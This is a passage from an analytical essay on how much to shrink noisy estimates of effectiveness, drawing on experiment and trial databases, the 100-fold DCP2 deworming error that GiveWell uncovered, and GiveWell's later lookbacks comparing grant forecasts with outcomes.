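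Azevedo and colleagues' 2019 overview applies this to individual results, using an index of 1.31 and a standard error of 0.0224%. An estimate 2.39 standard errors above zero is statistically significant by conventional tests, but a change with that estimate is worth only 0.01% on average. A planner should therefore keep 19% of the estimate and treat the rest as noise. At 3.61 standard errors, the change is worth 0.05% on average, or 62% of its estimate. At 6.7 standard errors, Tweedie's formula implies keeping about 94%.

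This is the strongest evidence here for trusting outliers, but Azevedo and colleagues first removed experiments that showed any sign of technical problems. They warn that a few large flukes can make thin-tailed true effects appear heavy-tailed. Someone who trusted outliers in unchecked results would place the most trust in those with the worst bugs. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against extending the findings to smaller products or anti-poverty programmes.

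Azevedo and colleagues show that if the tails are heavy enough, with an index below 3, a company does better to test every idea with fewer users than to run large tests of a selected few, because even a small test can detect a huge effect. They estimate that a test at Bing with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million.

### Clinical trials

Medical trials are much noisier than Bing's experiments. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected results from 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They divided each result by its standard error to get a z-value. If the errors follow a bell curve, a z-value is the trial's true effect measured in standard errors (its *signal-to-noise ratio*) plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.

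Van Zwet and colleagues found that a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, fits the z-values well. Subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve gives the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios. The median size of the ratio is only 0.84, so a typical trial had a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect at the usual 5% level. Most researchers plan for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that would matter to patients, but many treatments turn out to have smaller effects, so van Zwet and colleagues stress that these trials were not necessarily planned badly.

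For a just-significant result (z = 1.96), the median overestimate is a factor of 1.7, and the posterior mean calculated from the four curves is 63% of the estimate. A planner can do the same calculation for any z-value by shrinking the estimate under each curve, then averaging the shrunken estimates with more weight on the curves that fit the result better.

The right discount depends heavily on which trials the planner compares against. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) fits the same kind of model to 178 late-stage ("phase 3") trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. A just-significant result from one of these trials needs to be divided by only 1.15, which leaves 87% of it. By that stage, researchers have usually dropped the least promising treatments and can run larger trials.

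The table shows the fraction of an estimate that a planner should keep. The Cochrane columns come from evaluating the published mixtures at the z-values from the Bing analysis.

| Estimate, in standard errors from zero | All Cochrane trials | Phase 3 placebo trials | Bing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.39 | 68% | 87% | 19% |
| 3.61 | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| 6.7 | 92% | 92% | 94% |

In all three collections, extreme results keep a larger share of their estimated value than ordinary ones. That share rises most steeply at Bing, where most changes do nothing and a few have large effects. At 6.7 standard errors, the comparison group hardly matters, because sampling error almost never produces a result that extreme.

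These calculations account only for sampling error. They don't allow for a badly run trial, a misrecorded outcome or a difference between the trial's patients and those a health ministry wants to treat, so the discount they give is closer to a minimum than to a complete one.

### Very large effects from small studies

Doctors' suspicion of spectacular trials makes sense even if extreme results deserve more trust, because an estimated effect can be very large without being many standard errors from zero. A small trial has a large standard error, so it can produce an enormous estimate that is barely significant.

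Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, studied how such estimates changed in later trials. They looked for statistically significant results with an *odds ratio* of at least 5, meaning that the treatment multiplied or divided the odds of an outcome by 5 or more. For example, it might raise the recovery rate from 17% to 50%. They searched 228,220 trials on more than 85,000 topics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012), and examined random samples of the topics in detail.

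When the first trial on a topic found a very large effect, the median odds ratio was 11.88. Pooling that trial with the others on the same topic reduced the median to 4.20. When a later trial produced the very large effect, pooling reduced the median from 10.02 to 2.60. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds ratios, these are reductions of 42% and 59%. More than 90% of the very large effects did not hold up, according to KQED, a public broadcaster that interviewed Ioannidis. In the whole database, only one treatment, a way of oxygenating the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure, had a large, well-supported survival benefit.

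The Cochrane model predicts some of this. If two trials both find an odds ratio of 5, but one has a z-value of 1.96 and the other 10, shrinking the logarithms gives odds ratios of about 2.8 for the noisy trial and 4.7 for the precise one. Most of the very large effects came from small trials, so they should shrink a lot.

But they shrank more than the model predicts. At z-values of 2 to 3, the model predicts a reduction of only 27% to 37% in the logarithm. The pooled results include the trial that produced the extreme estimate, so they are probably still too high. For the later trials, the extra shrinkage occurred partly because Pereira and colleagues chose topics where an earlier trial had not found a very large effect. Publication bias and differences between patients could also contribute.

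In noisy trials, the model may also assume true effects that are too large. Van Zwet and colleagues assume that the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't depend on the standard error, so if one trial's standard error is ten times another's, its expected true effect is also ten times as large. This is partly reasonable in medicine, because researchers who expect a big effect can plan a smaller trial, but it can be badly wrong in other fields.

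A published experiment with 919 visits to a website found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised the click rate by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which was statistically significant.

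The original result was about 2.1 standard errors above zero. A planner who treated it as a typical Cochrane trial would expect a true increase of about 36%. But Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of such experiments, say effects are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1%, the original result, with a standard error of about 27%, shrinks to an expected increase of 0.08%. That is somewhat too low, but far closer to the repeat results than 36%. The planner needs to compare the standard error with the size of true effects in that field, and the z-value doesn't contain that information.

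Knowing the usual size of effects can also expose mistakes. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to reduce the outcome by 15%. Staff thought this was implausibly large and asked a statistician to investigate. The cause was a bug in how the software assigned visitors to the two versions or recorded them.

### Missing results and different settings

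An estimate can be too high because the planner picked the highest one, because unfavourable results never reached the planner, or because the programme works less well in a new place. These causes often act together but need different corrections. Shrinkage with the right prior corrects for picking the highest estimate.

Publication bias can make the prior wrong. If journals reject insignificant results, the published z-values are too spread out, and a model that subtracts only sampling error will overestimate how much true effects vary and shrink every estimate too little. To avoid this, the planner also has to model the missing results.

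Selective reporting appears to be fairly limited in the Cochrane data. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) estimates its strength with a parameter that equals 1 if there is none. The plausible range includes 1 under every prior tested, with upper limits between 2 and 3, which fits earlier findings of some but limited publication bias. However, to allow for selection, the method keeps only 6,119 of 23,551 results, and its conclusions about true effects usually become much less precise.

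Publication bias is a bigger problem for research on nudges, which are small changes in how governments or companies present a choice. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with all 126 trials by two large US nudge units, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the proportion of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

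DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge. A planner shouldn't cut the estimated effect of every published nudge by 84%, because the comparison is between different nudges, not repeated estimates of the same ones, and because a large published trial needs less correction than a small one.

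Real differences between settings matter most when a planner wants to copy a programme that worked elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which has a death rate in Burkina Faso about five times that in Kenya and 50 times that in India. An estimate of the benefit of bednets could be accurate for Burkina Faso and still be 50 times too high for India.

Vivalt's work on impact evaluations in developing countries, quoted by 80,000 Hours, measures how well earlier studies of a programme predict the next one. The median gap between the predicted effect and the next study's result is 99%. If earlier studies of an education programme found an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations in test scores, the next study has only about an even chance of finding a gain between 0 and 1 standard deviations. Across programmes, the average error is 0.18 standard deviations, larger than the average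 effect of 0.12.

This gap overstates the error in the earlier studies, because it also includes the next study's sampling error and real differences between places. Repeating studies in both old and new settings could separate these. Suppose 40% of the variance in results comes from differences between programmes that hold everywhere, 30% from the setting and 30% from sampling error. The results of two studies of the same programme will then have a correlation of 0.7 if they share a setting and 0.4 if they don't. A government should therefore give the same result a weight of 0.7 when deciding whether to continue a programme where researchers tested it, and 0.4 when deciding whether to copy it elsewhere.

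### Forecasts for public projects

Forecasts for large public projects are also often biased toward optimism. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for about 2,000 public investments. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower.

The two errors compound in the ratio of benefits to costs. If a railway costs 40% more than forecast and delivers 20% less benefit, its ratio is 0.8/1.4, or about 57%, of the forecast ratio. A planner who knew that this happened to every railway could multiply every forecast ratio by 0.57, which would not change the ranking. Shrinkage would still be necessary if some forecasts were much worse than others.

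Part of the average shortfall could be the optimizer's curse, since governments usually build the projects with the most attractive forecasts and no one learns the actual costs and benefits of the rest. The record of completed projects is a good guide to how much a government should discount an approved project, but it can't show how much of the discount is due to biased forecasters.

### Measured shrinkage by field

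The table brings the evidence together. The percentages aren't all measures of the same thing, and only some come from repeated tests.

| Field | What was compared | Typical shrinkage | Did extremes shrink more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable and policy programmes (80,000 Hours) | Spread of estimates, with a judgement about error | Advantage of the top 2.5% over the mean falls from 8–20 times to 3–10 times | Unknown |
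| All Cochrane trials (van Zwet and colleagues) | Estimates and inferred true effects | 37% if just significant | No: 8% at 6.7 standard errors |
| Phase 3 placebo trials | Estimates and inferred true effects | 13% if just significant | No: 8% at 6.7 standard errors |
| Very large medical effects (Pereira and colleagues) | Single trials and pooled results | 42–59% of the log odds ratio | Yes, compared with what the Cochrane model predicts |
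| Bing experiments (Azevedo and colleagues) | Estimates and inferred true effects | 81% at 2.39 standard errors | No: 6% at 6.7 standard errors |
| Meta experiments (Mudd and colleagues) | 167 experiments and their repeats | Not reported as a percentage | Probably not: shrinking extremes less gave better predictions |
| Rounded buttons (Kohavi and colleagues) | One small experiment and three very large ones | About 99% | Only one case |
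| Development programmes (Vivalt) | Predictions from earlier studies and the next result | Median gap of 99%, in either direction | Unknown |
| Nudges (DellaVigna and Linos) | Journal articles and all trials by two nudge units | Average effect 84% lower | Unknown |
| Public projects (Flyvbjerg and Bester) | Forecasts and outcomes | Costs higher and benefits lower on average | Unknown |

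## The deworming estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100

In 2011 GiveWell rebuilt a published cost-effectiveness estimate from its inputs, which few people have done. The estimate was one of the most attractive figures in global health, the cost of treating children for soil-transmitted worms (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm). The pills are so cheap that programmes usually give them to every child in a school without testing for infection.

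The figure came from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), the source of Ord's 108 estimates. DCP2 listed deworming at $3.41 per DALY averted, second only to hygiene promotion among its interventions. At that price, $1 of deworming would do as much good as about $34 of family planning or more than $90 of treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The World Bank and WHO were among the organisations behind DCP2, and the chapter on worms had 18 authors. Researchers and charities cited the estimate widely.

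GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how its staff came to doubt the estimate because it didn't fit what they knew about the costs and effects of treatment, and because another study had put the cost at $280 per DALY. They corresponded with six scholars over several months. A volunteer, Jonah Sinick, built his own estimate from the sources that the chapter's authors recommended and got a much higher cost than the published one. GiveWell eventually obtained the original spreadsheet, which contained five errors. Correcting them raised the cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY.

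### The check that exposed the errors

The calculation takes the number of schoolchildren with each symptom of infection and assumes that treatment cures them for one year. It then multiplies the number cured by the symptom's *disability weight*, the fraction of full health that the symptom takes away, to get the DALYs averted.

GiveWell noticed that nearly all of the benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. In the spreadsheet, about 22% of children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America had it, and its disability weight was 0.463, compared with 0.6 for blindness. If these inputs were right, more than a fifth of these children had a mental disability nearly as bad as blindness, and one pill could completely cure it for a year.

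The region had 110 million children of that age, so the inputs implied an annual loss of

110 million × 0.22 × 0.463 ≈ 11.2 million DALYs

The official figure for the same children, covering every symptom of roundworm, was 31,000 DALYs. The implied loss was about 360 times higher than that, and 12 times higher than the official worldwide total for roundworm, 915,000.

GiveWell could tell that something was wrong without knowing the correct value of any input, because the inputs combine into a total disease burden that other researchers have estimated separately. Finding the contradiction required seeing the inputs, since the headline cost of $3.41 per DALY is surprising but possible for such a cheap treatment.

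### What went wrong in the spreadsheet

Three of the five errors inflated the benefit from treating cognitive impairment.

| Input for cognitive impairment from roundworm | Value in the spreadsheet | Correct value | Benefit overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk children who have the symptom | 100% | 5% | 20 times |
| Number of children that includes 45,060 at risk | 208,530 | 1,000,000 | 4.8 times |
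| Disability weight | 0.463 | 0.024 | 19 times |

The first two errors came from misreading an ambiguously labeled table in an unpublished paper. The table's entry for these children, 4,506, was the number per 100,000 who were at risk of the symptom. The paper said elsewhere that only about 5% of such children develop it, but the spreadsheet's author treated all the at-risk children as ill.

The author also scaled the entry up to 45,060, which is correct for 1 million children, but the spreadsheet applied it to the 208,530 children aged 5 to 14 in a population of 1 million. Together, these two errors turned a prevalence of about 0.23% into 22%.

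The third error was in the official list of disability weights, where someone had switched the weights for cognitive impairment and intestinal blockage. GiveWell became suspicious because the same impairment had a weight of only 0.024 when the other two worms caused it. One of the scholars responsible for the list confirmed the switch and said WHO had already corrected it in its own spreadsheets. The weight in the deworming spreadsheet matched the published one, so checking the spreadsheet against its source would not have caught the mistake.

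The other two errors concerned whipworm. One was another pair of switched weights, and the other was a symptom duration of 0.05 years that should have been one year. After GiveWell fixed the three large errors, fixing these two made deworming look better.

The three large errors multiply to a factor of about 1,850, but the estimated cost per DALY rose by a factor of only 96. The total benefit is a sum over several symptoms, and most of them were inflated much less than the one that had supplied nearly all of the benefit. After the corrections, that symptom supplied only about 5% of the total.

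DCP2 contained a separate error of about the same size for schistosomiasis, another worm disease. One page correctly gave the cost of treatment as $336 to $692 per DALY, while another gave it as $3.36 to $6.92. The calculation was right, but the decimal point was misplaced in print.

GiveWell made mistakes too. Its first email to the spreadsheet's author listed only four of the five errors and badly misjudged the long-term effects. David Barry, a GiveWell supporter, later reported in *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness* another error in the DCP2 spreadsheet and a faulty formula in GiveWell's own, which changed the result by about 10%.

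### How wrong the original estimate was

With the mistakes corrected, DCP2's method gives $326, but it counts only one year of relief, and some children who develop cognitive impairment keep it for life. When GiveWell included long-term effects, the cost fell to $138. Sinick's independent estimate was lower still, mainly because he assumed that treating a child costs $0.085 instead of $0.225. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming in general, not only for soil-transmitted worms, was $30 to $80.

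| Comparison | Cost per DALY | Original too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| DCP2's method with the errors corrected | $326.43 | 96 times |
| The same, with long-term effects | $138.28 | 41 times |
| Sinick's independent estimate | $82.54 | 24 times |
| GiveWell's best estimate in 2011 | $30 to $80 | 9 to 23 times |

The factor of 100 therefore measures the mistakes in the calculation. The original estimate was probably off from the true value by less, perhaps a factor of 9 to 23, because leaving out long-term benefits partly offset the mistakes.

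The choice of comparison can change the decision. The World Bank initially called anything under $100 per DALY highly cost-effective. Deworming meets that threshold at $3.41 and at $30 to $80, but not at $138 or $326. Someone who corrected only the arithmetic could have rejected a good programme.

The median of Ord's 108 estimates is 5 DALYs per $1,000, or $200 per DALY. Deworming was 59 times as cost-effective as the median according to the original estimate, and 2.5 to 7 times according to GiveWell's best estimate. Shrinking the original estimate in the same way as the estimate for Ord's best programme would have given about 8 times the median, without seeing the spreadsheet. That is close to GiveWell's range, but one success is not much evidence that the method works in general.

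### A second estimate, from a trial in Kenya

Over half of the benefit in GiveWell's corrected calculation came from preventing lifelong cognitive impairment, and Barry points out that the weight of 0.024 for that impairment is little more than a guess. In 2012 GiveWell therefore began to rely mainly on a trial in Busia, Kenya, where children in schools that started deworming earlier received about 2.4 more years of treatment than children in the other schools. Researchers surveyed them roughly 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell pooled the results and estimates that the extra treatment raised income or spending by about 11%.

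This is a huge return on pills that cost about $1 per child to deliver. GiveWell counts only 13% of it, which leaves a gain of about 1.4%. The reasons Salisbury gives for the cut are that nobody has replicated the result elsewhere and that it seems too large given the treatment's modest effects on outcomes like years of schooling.

Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, of the charity research group SoGive, add that the evidence is statistically weak. The gain in earnings has a p-value of 0.297, meaning that if deworming had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The p-value for spending is 0.058. Two reviews of about 50 trials also found that mass deworming does little for health, nutrition or education in the short run, so it is unclear how it could raise incomes decades later. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues also cite evidence that points to large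 benefits, from a study of the treated children's siblings and neighbours and from a second, smaller experiment in Busia.

A 2018 GiveWell working paper, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, shows how staff turned such doubts into a number. At the time, the pooled gain in income was about 14%. The paper considers three ways that deworming might raise income. For each, it uses the short-term evidence to form a prior for the gain, then updates that prior on the trial's result.

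| Possible route to higher income | Posterior mean for the gain | Share of the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 0.54% | 4% |
| Better cognition | 2.0% | 14% |
| More schooling | 2.2% | 16% |

Trials measured weight precisely and found almost no improvement, so a large effect on income through weight is unlikely. Trials of cognition also found no improvement, but they were so imprecise that they could easily have missed a real one. The prior for cognition is therefore wider, and the Kenyan result shifts it more. The paper adopts the highest figure, 16%, because deworming needs only one working route to raise income. Picking the highest of three uncertain figures tends to overstate the effect, but 16% could also be too low if the effects of the routes add up.

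Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, gives more recent numbers: a prior of about 1%, a measured effect of about 10% and a best guess of about 1.4%. GiveWell reaches its best guess informally, but the shrinkage formula for bell curves shows what it implies. With the pooled gain of 10.9%,

1.4 = 1 + w × (10.9 − 1), so w ≈ 0.04

GiveWell in effect assumes that the trial's error is about five times as spread out as the plausible true effects. Most of the 1.4% comes from the prior, since the same formula would still give 0.96% if the trial had found no gain. It would therefore be misleading to describe the 1.4% as 13% of the trial's finding.

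The 13% is meant to predict what a perfect repeat of the trial would find under the same conditions. GiveWell makes a separate cut because worm infections were much more common in Busia than in most places where charities now work. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative* (2023) puts infection at 5% to 21% of the trial's level. Together, the two adjustments leave only 0.7% to 2.7% of the measured gain. GiveWell (2017) described an earlier version of this discount as two factors of ten, one for lower infection and one for caution. Deworming can still look good after such a cut because it is cheap, at $0.65 to $1.52 per child in the 2023 programmes.

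### The dispute over decay

GiveWell used to assume that the gain in income lasts for 40 years without shrinking. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, pointed out that the measured gain gets smaller from one follow-up to the next. It estimated that the gain shrinks by about 12% a year and that this cuts the total benefit by 60%. Nearly all of the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended would then have fallen below its minimum for funding, 10 times the value of giving cash.

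Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that there was some evidence of decay but made three objections to the size of the cut. The first was that the Happier Lives Institute had started the decline from too low a value. It used the average gain across the three follow-ups, but if benefits are falling, the early gains must be above that average. With a decay of 12% a year, the gain at the first follow-up would be about 1.7 times the average. The Happier Lives Institute later conceded that a higher starting value was reasonable and would make the cut much smaller.

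Cohen also argued that the decline might not be real. The estimates are imprecise, and the surveys changed over time. For example, many participants were still in school at the first follow-up, and researchers began counting farming profits only at the second.

The third objection concerned the 87% discount. GiveWell had told the Happier Lives Institute that it would reduce this discount if it added one for decay. The institute thought this was arbitrary, since an analyst who finds a mistake in one part of a model shouldn't change another part to keep the answer plausible. Cohen replied that the discount depends on how far the measured gain is from the prior, so a smaller measured gain needs a smaller percentage discount.

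Cohen is right about this if the prior is right. With a weight of 0.04, halving the measured gain from 10.9% to 5.5% lowers the best guess only from 1.4% to about 1.2%. Taking off 60% for decay and then 87% for doubt would count much of the same doubt twice. But this arithmetic supports another of the Happier Lives Institute's complaints, that GiveWell should say clearly when an estimate depends almost entirely on its prior beliefs.

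In 2023 GiveWell published its revised estimate. Cohen started from a constant gain of 1% and updated it separately for each follow-up.

| Years after treatment | Measured gain (in logarithms) | Share kept | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The measured gain falls by 72% over the ten years, but the best guess falls by only 19%, because shrinkage pulls all three figures toward the same prior. If the decline continues for the rest of people's working lives, the total benefit is also 19% lower than with a constant gain. Cohen gave this version and the constant one equal weight, which cut the estimated benefit by about 10%.

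Whether a 10% cut is enough depends mainly on the prior. If the effects of similar programmes usually fade, the cut should be larger. The Happier Lives Institute had found that the benefits of cash transfers and psychotherapy fade, and it regards fading as normal. Cohen looked at ten long-running studies of childhood programmes and conditions. Effects seemed to shrink in three and grow in two, and the results were mixed in the other five. Cohen calls this review shallow and has low confidence in it.

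### Where the estimate stands now

Lewit-Mendes and colleagues spent about 200 hours on their own assessment and concluded that deworming is worth 6 to 10 times as much as cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 at the time. Their estimate is lower mainly because treated children may have got better jobs at the expense of other workers. Comparing treated and untreated schools would then exaggerate the benefit to society, and so would a perfect repeat of the trial. GiveWell deducts 3% for this possibility. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues think the deduction should be much larger, since nobody has a better explanation for such large gains. Their deduction lowers the share of the measured gain that they keep to 8.6%, and other changes lower it to 7.2%. They acknowledge that the size of the deduction rests partly on intuition and that others could reasonably disagree.

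GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities in 2022. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs. Are the worm wars back?* reports that GiveWell still considered deworming highly cost-effective but too uncertain for the list. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) estimated that deworming was 11 to 15 times as good as cash in Nigeria and 10 times as good in one province of Pakistan.

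GiveWell (2025) no longer treats deworming as a high priority and plans to reduce its funding over time. One reason is that the grants take a lot of staff time for their size. Another is that the model assumes infections would return to their original level if GiveWell stopped paying. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from 32% in 2012 to 6% about a decade later, and nobody knows how far it would rise again without the funding. GiveWell says its model probably overestimates the value of continuing there.

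GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), published in January 2026, reviews about $10 million in grants to support India's national deworming programme. In five states, the share of children treated rose from about 55% to 80% within three years. If the grants caused all of that rise, they were about 25 times as cost-effective as giving cash. GiveWell thinks coverage would have improved without them, and its best guess is 8 times, with a 25th percentile of 2 and a 75th of 16. GiveWell did not revisit the assumed effect on income, which still depends mostly on the Kenyan trial.

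New results from that trial are mixed. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* reports that children of the treated group were 23% less likely to die before the age of five. The Happier Lives Institute found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on the participants' long-term happiness. Both results come from the same experiment, so neither is an independent replication.

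### What one case can and cannot show

The 100-fold error in DCP2 got past 18 authors and several major institutions. It also shows how such an error reaches the top of a ranking. If three independent mistakes are each equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, all three will raise it only one time in eight. But the estimates that all three raise look best, so funders notice them.

We can't infer from this case how common such errors are, because GiveWell chose the estimate for ranking second in DCP2 and looking wrong. Estimates chosen this way are more likely than most to contain mistakes. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Nick Beckstead warned against dismissing the rest of DCP2 because of one estimate. A GiveWell employee replied that there were two, counting the misprint for schistosomiasis. Beckstead pointed out that both came from the same chapter, and so from the same group of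 people.

After the discovery, Beckstead thought there was a 10% chance that simple mistakes had made any other highly rated DCP2 estimate wrong by a factor of 100, up from about 3%. He put the chance of an error by a factor of 10 at 30%. Even a 10% chance would not mean that DCP2's authors were generally careless. In the earlier model of blunders, inflating just 1 in 10,000 estimates 100-fold is enough to make about 9% of the extreme ones false.

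Another commenter, Will Crouch, worried that GiveWell's critical attitude would lead it to find mostly errors that make a programme look better than it is. If DCP2's estimates are this noisy, some programmes may be much better than they appear, and nobody had looked for those.

The Kenyan estimate is even weaker evidence about how far estimates typically fall. GiveWell identified the spreadsheet cells that were wrong in the DCP2 estimate, but its 87% cut to the Kenyan income gain is a judgement about what is plausible, and no later trial has tested it. Counting the cut as a measured error would assume that GiveWell's prior is correct.

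To find out how often cost-effectiveness estimates contain large blunders, someone would have to audit a random sample, including programmes in the middle and at the bottom of the list. GiveWell said it would welcome such an audit of DCP2 but could not practically do it itself.

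## Charity estimates compared with later evidence

For some programmes other than deworming, GiveWell now has better evidence than when it made its original estimates. In July 2025 it began publishing *lookbacks*, which compare what it expected from a grant with what it thinks happened, typically two or three years later. At least nine of the lookbacks published by June 2026 have both an earlier and a later estimate. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a public GiveWell webinar, co-founder Elie Hassenfeld says that, as far as he knows, funders very rarely make such systematic comparisons.

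In 2024, GiveWell raised its estimate of what cash transfers achieve but kept the old figure as its benchmark, so the multiples of cash below all use the same unit.

### What a lookback can observe

A lookback can measure how much a charity spent, how many people it reached and whether they used what they were given, but usually not how many deaths the programme prevented. New Incentives, for example, pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell can count the children who enrol and see whether they complete their vaccinations, but its estimate of the programme's effect comes from an older trial. The later figure for deaths averted therefore repeats the original calculation with some newer inputs.

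Comparing an earlier estimate with a later one won't reveal a wrong assumption that both share, so the gap between them can be much smaller than the error in either. For example, GiveWell's lookback on chlorine dispensers didn't collect new evidence on how much clean water reduces child deaths. Its best guess was a 6% reduction, with a 25th percentile of 3% and a 75th percentile of 10%.

Lookbacks can also contain mistakes. GiveWell published its first two on 9 July 2025 and found an error in the New Incentives calculation on 21 July. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, correcting the cost per death averted raised the estimated number of deaths averted by $120 million of funding from about 27,000 to about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that this total was misleading because it included money not yet spent and infants not yet enrolled. The corrected lookback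 covers only the first $17 million.

### Programmes that cost half as much as expected

GiveWell made that $17 million grant in 2020, expecting it to avert about 4,300 deaths. In July 2025 it raised that estimate to 7,900, and its cost-effectiveness estimate for the original three states rose from 11 to 25 times the benchmark. The main cause was that enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of the expected $40. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's efforts to save money and the falling value of the Nigerian currency, but it hasn't worked out how much each contributed.

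Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and other nutrients to flour, also became cheaper as it grew. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, the charity expanded from seven mills to 125 in the three years after an $8.2 million grant in 2021. The cost per person was about half what GiveWell had expected, and in May 2026 GiveWell estimated that the grant had been about twice as cost-effective as projected. Fortify Health's *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash* gives the cost-effectiveness estimates as 5x before and 12x after, for July 2022 to June 2025.

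The 5x estimate was a reduction from January 2020, when GiveWell (2020) estimated that the programme would be worth about 11x once it reached full scale. The later result is close to 11x, so a planner in 2021 who relied on the most recent estimate would have been less accurate than one who used the 2020 estimate.

### Children who needed less help

Helen Keller Intl supports campaigns that give young children vitamin A, because a deficiency makes them more likely to die of infections. In 2021 GiveWell funded an expansion into five Nigerian states. It expected the $5.5 million spent in the first two years to avert about 2,200 deaths, but by July 2025 it had lowered its estimate to 450. Its cost-effectiveness estimate fell from 24x for the whole country to between 2x and 11x, depending on the state.

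New data showed that fewer Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A than GiveWell had believed, and that more would have received it without a campaign. Because these errors multiply, if the average child benefits half as much and the campaign reaches 60% fewer additional children, for example, the total benefit falls by 80%, roughly the reduction in this case. GiveWell remains very unsure how common the deficiency is, so its estimate could change again.

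Choosing among states can also lead to the optimizer's curse. A funder can do more good by concentrating on the states with the highest estimates, but GiveWell considers state-level data especially noisy. Helen Keller Intl left two states soon after starting work because new estimates put them below GiveWell's threshold, and vitamin A coverage there later fell. GiveWell now plans to check state estimates against other data and the views of health ministries before acting on them.

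### Chlorine dispensers with a third of the expected users

The largest disappointment came after an estimate rose sharply. Before 2020, GiveWell thought that Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers, which let people disinfect water as they collect it, were about as cost-effective as cash. It estimated that water treatment reduces child deaths by about 3%, but new studies raised that estimate to 14%. GiveWell then considered dispensers four to eight times as cost-effective as cash. In January 2022 it recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, whose cost-effectiveness it estimated at about seven times cash overall.

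The error was in the number of users. A separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action's monitoring had. Evidence Action then arranged a survey of 69 Kenyan villages and concluded that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers there than it had thought. GiveWell assumed 25% fewer users than previously thought in Uganda and Malawi, and in September 2025 it lowered its overall estimate to 5x.

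Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, for which GiveWell paid about $926,000, found a much larger gap. Only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as the monitoring implied, under 2 million instead of 5 million. In February 2026 GiveWell estimated the value of renewing the grant in those countries at about 2x, below its threshold of 8x, so it declined to renew.

GiveWell had twice corrected for this kind of error, but not by enough. In its 2022 model, it cut the monitoring figures by 10% in case they were too high, and in its 2025 model it cut them by 25% in Uganda and Malawi. The surveys implied a cut of about two-thirds. GiveWell had called the 25% "extremely rough", and a planner with only the Kenyan data could hardly have known the right number.

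Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, describes five or six small biases that together roughly tripled the apparent number of users. Staff tested for chlorine by matching a sample to a colour wheel, which takes some judgement. They tended to interview households that were more engaged with the programme, and they worked for the organisation whose results they were measuring. Six biases that each raise a count by 20% together multiply it by about 3. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the count, the typical error would be only about 1.6-fold. GiveWell says there was no fraud and credits Evidence Action with helping to expose the problem.

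GiveWell had also made formal forecasts about the grant, but checking them did not reveal the error. Six of its seven predictions about the monitoring data came true, more than its average confidence of 61% implied. One of the six was that people in new areas would use the dispensers at about the same rate as people in existing areas. GiveWell judged this prediction correct using the monitoring data, which probably overstated use in both areas.

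Evidence Action decided to leave Malawi, where it estimates a cost of $1,061 per DALY averted, but to keep 55% of the programme in Uganda, at $618 per DALY. It uses a different minimum standard from GiveWell's, so it kept part of a programme that GiveWell would no longer fund, even though both had the same disappointing data.

### Grants that came out near expectation

GiveWell's lookback on malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the best test of a final outcome. In June 2023, GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation $17.5 million for nets, a grant whose value it estimated at more than 10x. Campaigns there reach different provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. GiveWell reported in May 2026 that the campaigns had reduced the risk of death by about a quarter, very close to what its model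 had predicted. It considers the grant about as cost-effective as expected, or slightly more so.

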